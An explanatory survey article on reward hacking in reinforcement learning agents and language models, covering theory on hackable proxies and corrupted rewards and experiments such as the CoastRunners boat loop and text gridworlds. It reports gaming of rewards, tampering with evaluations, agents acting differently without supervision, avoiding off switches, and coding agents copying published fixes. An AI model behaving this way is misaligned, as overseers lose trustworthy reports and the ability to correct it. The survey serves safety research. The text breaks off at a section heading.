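# General versus case-by-case approaches to preventing misbehaviour in advanced reinforcement learning agents

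## Reinforcement learning agents and how they misbehave

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers call such a system an agent because it chooses actions in an environment, such as a video game, a factory floor or a computer terminal, to achieve a goal. Its designers write a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour during training, rather than instructions for how to act. A learning algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Agents of this kind have beaten top professionals at board games and video games, and engineers have used them to control plasma in fusion reactors.

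Reinforcement learning regularly produces behaviour that earns reward but that nobody wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, some of it welcome but much of it not, from the work of over 100 researchers. Designers can repair each failure when it appears or when they see it coming. They can also look for a change to the agent's objective, incentives or training that prevents a whole class of failures, including ones nobody has thought of. Open questions in AI safety include how far repairs will keep working as agents grow more capable, and whether anyone has a general remedy that holds up.

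### The training loop

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step *t* the agent observes the state of the environment, *S*ₜ, and takes an action, *A*ₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, the reward *R*ₜ₊₁. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In modern systems a neural network computes the policy, usually with some randomness, so the agent may take different actions in the same state.

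*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its running example. The agent moves around the grid, pushing rocks and diamonds, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. An untrained agent moves mostly at random. Sometimes it pushes a diamond towards the goal area, and training makes the moves that led to this more likely.

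Pushing a diamond across the grid takes many steps that earn nothing, so an agent that looked only at its next reward would never learn to do it. Training therefore aims at the return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps after the next reward adds about 0.37 to the return. Everitt and colleagues leave out the discount, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1, and add up the rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish).

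The last part of the loop is the policy update. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm for updating language models. The agent makes several attempts from the same starting point. The algorithm compares each attempt's total reward with those of the rest of the group, then adjusts the network so that actions from the better attempts become more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely. The agent then tries again with the new policy. The update depends only on the rewards, so it strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of the reason. It also cannot strengthen a behaviour that the agent has never tried.

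### Language models as agents

Most agents now in commercial use are language models, and reinforcement learning is one stage of their training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual sequence: developers train a network first on a large amount of raw data, then on examples of good answers, then by reinforcement learning on human feedback, and then by reinforcement learning on "verifiable" rewards, which a program can compute by checking the result.

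The loop described above also applies to a coding agent. The state is everything the model has seen so far: the task, the files it has opened, and the output of the commands it has run. An action is the next piece of text it writes, which may itself be a command. The reward often comes only once, at the end, in which case the return with no discount equals that reward. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, the system runs the task's tests on the agent's work when the agent stops, and the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 1,700 tasks. Their reward is the fraction of hidden checks that the agent's work passes, but it drops to zero if the work breaks any test of something that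 worked before.

Many tasks have no such tests. Whether an essay is clear or an answer tactful is a matter of judgement, so developers replace the tests with a judge. The judge may be a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a language model instructed to grade answers. Some developers also use judges alongside automatic checks, because models find ways to pass the checks without doing what the user asked. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out a drawback of this arrangement, which is that a second model has to run throughout training.

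### The boat that never finished

A test suite, a judge's grade and a game score are all proxy rewards. Each is an imperfect stand-in for the intended objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down. The standard illustration of this mismatch comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei.

Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score points only by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they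 reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Some invented numbers show why the return is higher in the lagoon. Suppose a boat on the course earns one point a second for sixty seconds, until the race ends, while a boat in the lagoon earns 0.8 points a second indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the course is worth about 45 points and the lagoon 80, because the boat in the lagoon keeps earning points after the sixty seconds are over.

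The learning algorithm worked as it should here. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that the fault in such cases generally lies in how the designers specified the task. The specification includes more than the scoring rule, and here the score and the layout of the track together produced the loop. Dharna and colleagues observe that rewarding the boat's player for items along a path is a sensible way to get the player to follow it, unless the items reappear.

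The same failure occurs in other games and in newer kinds of agent. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on a text version of a toy boat race, a small circuit with arrow tiles that reward the agent for crossing them in the right direction. A second score, hidden from the agent, tracked what the designers cared about. After training, the models had settled into stepping back and forth on a single tile. Their visible reward had risen to about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for an agent that completes laps. The models had shown no such gap before training, when they were bad at the game. The runs with the larger model stopped before it had fully converged, so its final behaviour is less certain.

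### Four ways to go wrong

The boat's behaviour is an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. An exploit is one particular way of doing this. In an example that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Other exploits take advantage of a bug in the simulator, and the reward itself may be reasonable. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by replacing it and a simulator bug by changing the environment, though Dharna and colleagues note that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

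In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one elsewhere. This can happen even when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

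Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary incompetence because the agent remains skilled. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent which flounders in a new situation tends to score around zero, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can score far lower. Agents trained in stages may also keep preferences from earlier stages. Brown and Young trained agents to seek one kind of object in a maze, then retrained many of them to seek another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. These were small networks in toy mazes, but language models also go through several stages of training, so the result is a reason to doubt that a correct reward in the last stage erases what the earlier ones taught.

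Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a program that plays a board game could, if it had the means, alter the sensor that counts the score. The boat, by contrast, left the score counter alone and earned its points under the rules. Amodei and colleagues treat tampering as one form of reward hacking, whereas Everitt and colleagues keep it separate from the gaming of a reward function. The distinction matters in practice because a better scoring rule does not help against an agent that can overwrite the score. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. By 2026 tampering had become an ordinary subject of experiment. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), for example, uses a training task in which a language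 model can manipulate its own evaluation, and classifies the result as reward hacking.

Harmful side effects are damage that an agent does while pursuing its goal because the reward function leaves out the thing damaged. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. It still completes the task its designers specified, but they left the vase out of the reward function. Anything left out has zero weight, so the agent may cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

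### Fixing a case and fixing a class

If the designers have thought of the vase beforehand, they can give the robot negative reward for knocking it over. This is a case-by-case fix, or patch, meaning a change aimed at a failure that someone has already seen or specifically foreseen. But Amodei and colleagues add that there may be many different kinds of "vase". The robot could short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list and penalise every possible disruption. A general solution is a change meant to prevent a whole class of failures, including ones nobody has listed. For the robot, it might be a penalty on changing its surroundings more than the task requires, if designers can define "changing its surroundings" well enough.

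Whether a general solution is worth looking for depends on whether the failures have anything in common. Amodei and colleagues think it more fruitful to trace bad reward functions to general causes than to treat each one as a separate lapse by a particular designer, to be fixed by writing a better one next time. One such cause is that an agent often perceives only part of what it is supposed to bring about. For example, a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and even a more careful designer would have to base its reward on what somebody or something can observe. This argument makes it plausible that the failures share causes, but it does not establish that there are equally general remedies.

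The designers could easily patch the boat game by taking the three targets out of the lagoon or stopping them from reappearing. Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that the agent would have circled forever on a slightly different layout, so the patch would probably have ended this loop. It would not have prevented a loop in another game whose designers had also used the score as the reward.

A general solution would change how the designers convey the objective to the agent. OpenAI suggested three ways to do this. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and OpenAI guessed that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the aim of a race is to finish. These methods are appealing because none is specific to lagoons or targets. OpenAI acknowledged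 that they may also fail. For example, an agent that has learned from many racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty could apply that lesson in a setting where leaving the road is disastrous.

A more direct way to convey the objective to a language model is to state it. Çağatan and Zhao tried this on their toy race with one model, without further training. Telling the model to complete laps raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22. This was a large improvement but still well short of what the track allowed, since a sibling model that reasons at length before acting reached 48 without the instruction.

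The two approaches differ in degree, and some measures fall between removing three targets and teaching an agent what races are for. The designers could make every target in the game count only once, which would stop this kind of loop on any track, or they could reward the boat for distance covered along the course. Mehta and colleagues give no reward at all if anything that worked before now fails its test. This rule is aimed at one foreseeable failure, but it covers every way of causing that failure that the old tests can detect. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. They made that change in response to a known failure, but it works by adding variety to the training, a remedy that applies much more widely.

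Broad methods also need patches. A reward model trained on human judgements is meant to cover cases that no designer listed, but Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that fooled its human evaluators by hovering a robot hand between the camera and an object, so that the hand appeared to be grasping the object. They note that when an agent exploits an error in a reward model, people can correct it with additional feedback. Such a correction responds to a failure someone has already seen.

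## Why a better learning algorithm is not enough

The boat in the lagoon outscored human players, so it succeeded by the usual test of a learning algorithm. Even if researchers built a learner that reliably earns high reward at any task where a person can, they would still have to make it useful and safe, and it is not obvious how. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in Arbital's *Problem*, an entry from his blog on AI control.

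Christiano works with episodic reinforcement learning, in which a learner faces a series of episodes in unknown environments and earns a reward in each. He calls a learner competitive with a fixed policy if, over every sequence of episodes, it earns almost as much total reward as that policy would have. The shortfall is called regret. If a person would earn 10 in each of 1,000 episodes and the learner earns 9,700 in total, its regret is 300. A learner is human-level if it is competitive with a particular person, and the regret indicates how much training it needs to reach that level.

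This guarantee covers only reward. If a person plays CoastRunners to win the race, a human-level learner must score nearly as many points as that person, and it can score more by circling in the lagoon. Christiano therefore measures usefulness separately, by what he calls the steering problem. The task is to take human-level abilities as a black box and write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. He thought a good reinforcement learner could probably acquire resources and influence effectively, but nobody knew how to build an equally effective agent that would eventually use them in ways its owners liked.

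Christiano considers assuming such a learner "almost a non-assumption". Any algorithm that performs well across a range of real environments could probably also perform well at episodic reinforcement learning, so whoever can build powerful AI of any kind can probably build this learner. His one optimistic assumption is that the learner maximises reward in each episode separately and ignores how one episode affects the next. He also thought it was probably justified to hope that people would learn to make AI useful before, or while, they learned to make reinforcement learners dangerously powerful, but he wanted an answer earlier because the stakes were high.

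### Problems that grow with capability

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues collected problems that they expected to remain or get worse as learning algorithms improved. One of their examples is an agent rewarded for its score in a video game. If it finds glitches that produce very high scores, it will exploit them and ignore the parts of the game its programmers care about. A more capable agent is better at finding glitches, so it may be less likely to win the game as intended.

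The four researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor presented six of these problems to a general audience in a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The table pairs each problem with an example from the talk and the research the group proposed.

| Problem | Example | Proposed research |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot easily evaluate the agent's actions | A story-writing system plagiarises, which is easier to do than to detect | Train the system to help its overseer judge its work |
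| The training data leave some cases open | A classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs meets a wild cat | Have the system recognise such cases and ask |
| Imitating people is difficult | An imitator departs from human behaviour too subtly for its judge to notice | Find conditions under which imitation is reliable |
| Goals about the real world are hard to specify | A sandwich-making robot takes control of its own reward button | Train agents to value the outcome itself |
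| Pursuing a goal has side effects | A robot raises its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.9999 percent by making human intervention less likely | Penalise large impacts, limit optimisation or remove the incentive |
| Odd cases still satisfy the goal | A sandwich is toxic or extremely small | Teach concepts that exclude atypical examples |

In the side-effects example, the robot is trying to put a sandwich in the room and causes trouble by trying too hard, so there is no reward hacking. The reward-button example also assumes that a capable agent will choose its actions to maximise future reward. Training on a reward does not always produce an agent that seeks it, since the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right instead. The side-effects and reward-button examples were predictions from the standard theory of reinforcement learning, not measurements, and the group presented them as such.

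Taylor and colleagues also consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing something it could discover, or being unable to think of a particular strategy. Many patches fail this test. For example, removing the targets from the lagoon works only as long as the agent does not find another loop.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

If the trouble is an imperfect proxy, designers might hope to find one that is imperfect but harmless, so that a strong learner could optimise it without risk. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Write *J*₁(π) for the return that a policy π can expect under the true reward and *J*₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

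*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π increases the proxy return but lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return within that set cannot lower the true return.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1, but the designers reward only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned, this proxy is unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, its true value is at least as high. If the designers reward only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. The designers can also safely ignore some differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen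 are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, they can safely reward each with 1. If the kitchen is worth 3, they cannot, because the robot would score higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

The safe proxies in this example stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

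Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, such as the set of all policies. Loosely, containing an open set means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities the designers could adjust slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

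The reason is that the expected return is linear in how often the agent does each thing:

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*^π(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all states *s* and actions *a*, and the visit count *F*^π(*s*, *a*) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Each reward function then rises steadily in one direction, like a tilted plane. If two planes tilt in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other, and a set with volume has room for that step.

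The theorem still applies if designers care only about the good policies that training is likely to produce, because the policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best also form a set with volume, however small the margin. It covers nearly deterministic policies, which take one particular action in each state with at least, say, 99 percent probability, for the same reason.

The result is different for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, such a set has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to their statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The case of two policies shows why. A proxy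 can only agree with the true reward about which is better, contradict it, or rate them equal, and none of these gives a useful proxy that differs from the true reward.

The corrected theorem is less useful to designers than it seems. Its proof constructs a safe proxy by starting from the true reward and gradually turning it towards its opposite until two policies first tie, but designers who could write down the true reward would have little need for a proxy. The theorem also does not show that any particular proxy, such as a test suite, is safe.

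Because of the impossibility theorem, a designer who wants a general solution cannot assume that an agent's reward for a narrow task is too modest to conflict with anything else people value. Skalse and colleagues point out that the narrow reward is a proxy for those broader values, and that the two will invariably be hackable. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of policies, controlling the optimisation or not optimising a reward at all.

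### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage a hackable proxy can do when it leaves out something a person values, which the impossibility theorem does not show. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes that the person values, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that proxy.

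Suppose an agent divides ten hours of work between making a vehicle faster and making it safer. If it spends *x* hours on speed, the result is worth √*x* + √(10 − *x*) to the owner, so each extra hour on either adds less than the one before. The agent's score counts only speed. It starts with one hour on speed and nine on safety, which is worth 1 + 3 = 4. Moving hours to speed increases the value at first, to about 4.47 at five hours each. But the score rises with every hour moved, so the agent continues until it spends all ten hours on speed, and a better algorithm would only get it there sooner. The result is then worth about 3.16, less than at the start.

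Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. The resulting loss can be limited. In this example, safety cannot fall below zero hours, so the vehicle keeps some value. Their main theorem gives two conditions for the loss to have no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For example, if safety were worth the logarithm of its hours, its value would drop without limit as the hours approached zero. The result does not depend on the robot's algorithm, but it does assume that the robot optimises the proxy as far as possible, whereas stopping at five hours would have been best for the owner.

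Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two solutions. One is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, the person could keep revising the proxy. In the vehicle example, the owner would reward speed until the agent has given it five hours, then stop the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeated revision guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and does not hinder the revisions. If the agent may waste resources, for example by giving up a lot of safety for a little speed, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

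This is a theoretical argument for repeated correction, but it relies on the strong assumption that the person sees the whole state of the world after each step and knows which attributes matter most at that moment. The theorem does not cover harm that the person fails to notice.

A proxy can also lead an agent badly astray by adding a small reward in the wrong place. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a valuable goal through a state that is useful only as a step towards it. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, after which the agent needs 1,000 steps to reach it again. Pursuing the goal then yields an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy adds a reward of 5 per step in the intermediate state, the agent maximises its proxy reward by staying there forever, so it never reaches the goal. The proxy's error at each step is only a twentieth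 of the reward for reaching the goal. The paper proves its result for just one carefully chosen environment, but that is enough to refute the assumption that a small error in the reward can cause only a small loss.

### When the reward signal is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tests mathematically whether a more sophisticated learner could work out that its reward is faulty and correct for it. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function may make different from the true one. The model covers reward hacking, faulty sensors and reward tampering, because in each case the agent receives a high observed reward in a state whose true reward is low.

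The first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret here means how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knows the truth. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, while the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same numbers. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t* over *t* steps, so the more it collects in one, the less it collects in the other.

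Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. More intelligence does not help the robot, because nothing in its data shows whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

The theorem allows for any corruption, which is more than most real settings involve. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the task much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are common. They considered two ideal agents, one that maximises the observed reward and another that uses it only as evidence about the true reward. They constructed a class of environments that meet these assumptions, with at most two corrupt states in each, where both agents do almost as badly as possible. With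 100 states at risk of corruption, each agent's worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The second agent fails because it never learns which states are corrupt.

Richer data can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other observation can contradict a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which corrupts what the agent observes there. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, it can be certain of both values, because a false report would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only that the true values are 1 and 0, respectively.

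More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite time, and its average regret per step then falls to zero. This requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states, which guarantees that most of the reports are correct. The extra data could come from watching an expert, from stories, or from occasional careful human evaluations, all of which are ways of learning the objective from people. The result applies well to sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is. It applies less well if people make systematic mistakes, because every report may then contain the same error.

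### A correct reward and a wrong model of the world

An agent with a perfect reward function can still go wrong if it plans with imperfect predictions. Many agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and use it to choose or practise their behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of hackable rewards to this case. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. On any set of policies with volume, every world model is exploitable unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model and the real environment, or all score equally in one of them.

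The proof had to differ from that of Skalse and colleagues because the expected return is not linear in the environment's transition probabilities. It compares how small changes to a policy affect its return in the model and in reality. If some change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two rankings of policies must be identical. The argument applies to any two ways of valuing policies, so it also proves the earlier theorem about rewards.

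The guarantee for finite sets of policies does not carry over to world models. In the paper's counterexample, every possible world model ranks a task's three policies in the same order, so no model can differ from reality and still be safe. This failure is fairly mild, because no model can be exploited in this task either. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow a safe imperfect model.

A weaker guarantee is available if designers tolerate small mistakes. The model and reality may then disagree about a pair of policies, as long as they do not both prefer opposite policies by more than a margin ε. Let *h* = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that the agent looks ahead, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the margin of disagreement cannot exceed

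ε = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the agent looks about 10 steps ahead and the margin is about 0.09, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it looks about 100 steps ahead and the margin is about 9, out of 100. Looking ten times as far ahead makes the possible mistake about a hundred times as large, or ten times as large relative to the maximum return. Better learning helps here because an agent can reduce δ by gathering more data about its environment, but more data of the same kind does not correct a wrong reward function.

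### From possible failures to likely ones

All these results concern the worst case. Skalse and colleagues prove that a misranked pair of policies exists, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one, and if it did, the loss might be tiny. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts some harmless pairs. For example, an agent that learns to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead. That would earn less proxy reward and be far better, but nobody worries that training will miss this policy. The results about rewards and world models cover environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends on the current state and action.

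Evidence from actual training is more mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for several environments. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe cases where the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then dropped sharply while the proxy kept rising. A proxy that has worked so far may therefore stop working when the learner improves.

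Other researchers have looked for a more practical definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that designers of complex tasks nearly always misspecify the reward, so a definition that rules out every imperfect proxy is of limited use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out their alternative formally. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the behaviour the designers already have. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The boat example probably meets this definition with human players as the reference, since people who score well presumably also tend to make progress, whereas the agent in the lagoon never finishes. A proxy that ranks a few policies wrongly but still leads to an improvement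 over the reference policy is not hackable under this definition.

### The gridworlds of 2017

Researchers can measure the gap between a reward and the intended objective only where they know both. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small environments for this purpose. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In several, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The agent sees this reward but never sees a second score, the performance function, which captures what the designers want.

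In one environment, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The visible reward does not depend on where the box ends up, but the performance function deducts 10 points for leaving it in a corner and 5 for leaving it against a wall.

Leike and colleagues distinguish specification problems, where the visible reward and the hidden score differ, from robustness problems, where the two are the same but hard to earn safely or under changed conditions. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they scored poorly on the hidden score in the specification problems. They also struggled to reach the maximum score in the robustness problems.

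The researchers expected the first failure because neither algorithm could account for a score it could not see. They concede that one could call the test unfair to the agent, but argue that real designers often face the same situation. The researchers built the specification problems so that the two scores would diverge, so the experiment demonstrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs.

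### The gridworlds with language models

Language models have knowledge that the agents of 2017 lacked. They might recognise that a racetrack is for racing, or that a box in a corner is stuck. Çağatan and Zhao, whose toy boat race is one of these gridworlds, converted nine of them to text and tested four large models without further training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The instructions gave the model the grid, its own symbol and the four possible moves, but no goal or description of the reward. The table gives average scores for two of the models on the five specification problems.

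| Environment | What the hidden score measures | GPT-5-mini: visible / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | Reaching the goal without trapping the box | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat race | Progress around the track | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that are really watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Absent supervisor | The same conduct with or without supervision | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
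| Off switch | Reaching the goal without avoiding interruption | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

The hidden score is well below the visible one in three of the five environments. This gap reflects how the models behave by default. They did not know what earned reward and so could hardly have been exploiting it, which makes Çağatan and Zhao's description of the result as specification gaming that emerges without training too strong for this part of the study. A high hidden score can also be an accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the off-switch problem because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect.

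The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward of four environments. In the two environments that were specification problems, training raised both the visible reward and the hidden score from near the minimum, but raised the visible reward further. In the absent-supervisor environment, the largest model went from about −62 on both to roughly 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. The same happened in the boat race, where the models looped on a single tile.

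Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a failure of exploration. In their account, the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and settle on it before they find the intended one. They tried several standard remedies. Crediting individual steps rather than whole episodes made no difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut but did not prevent it, and letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two did not help. A small bonus for random behaviour had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

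Exploration seems to be only part of the explanation. In the boat race, the trained models earned about 22 points of visible reward by stepping back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by completing laps. A model that discovered laps would therefore have gained very little by switching to them. In the supervisor environment, the shortcut earns more visible reward whenever no penalty applies, so a perfect learner would take it.

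In the two robustness problems, by contrast, the visible reward is the intended one. In one, the test layout differs from the training layout. The untrained models scored about −52 to −60, and training steadily improved them. In the other, an island surrounded by water, most of the trained models walked into the water, because drowning ended the episode and so lost fewer points than wandering. This was a failure of learning, since reaching the goal would have earned far more. In one run the 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach it, scoring about 45, though Çağatan and Zhao caution that its other runs did not. A better learning algorithm could plausibly solve the island problem, but it would not solve the boat race, because the reward there barely distinguishes completing laps from going in loops.

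*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the gridworlds and gives the agent one-bit warnings of danger, separate from the reward. The researchers tell the agent how the grid works but not what makes an action dangerous. In one grid, an item is worth 5 points but makes 90 percent of the agent's later actions random, and the agent has to learn from experience to leave it alone. The researchers also wrote five text versions of the same problems, set in ordinary office and software work such as moving a database or handling support tickets.

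## How failures are fixed one at a time

Most developers fix misbehaviour as they find it. They run the agent on its tasks, search the records for reward it should not have received, trace each case to a cause, make a change and retrain.

A typical example comes from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on a family of language models. Many of its training tasks asked an agent to fix a bug in an open-source project and used the project's tests to determine the reward. In early experiments, the agent sometimes looked up the fix that the project's maintainers had already published and copied it. The copied code passed the tests, so training made copying more common. This could happen even with good tests, because the environment gave the agent access to the answer. Xiaomi's engineers therefore cut off network access and deleted the later versions of the code from the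 project's history.

The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. An agent can earn full reward for bad work because the tests omit a requirement, or because it can edit the program that scores it. To tell such cases apart, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the four attempts and compared its verdicts with the rewards. A passing attempt that the second agent judged wrong suggested that the tests missed something, and a failing attempt that it judged right suggested that they were too strict.

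### Changes to the reward

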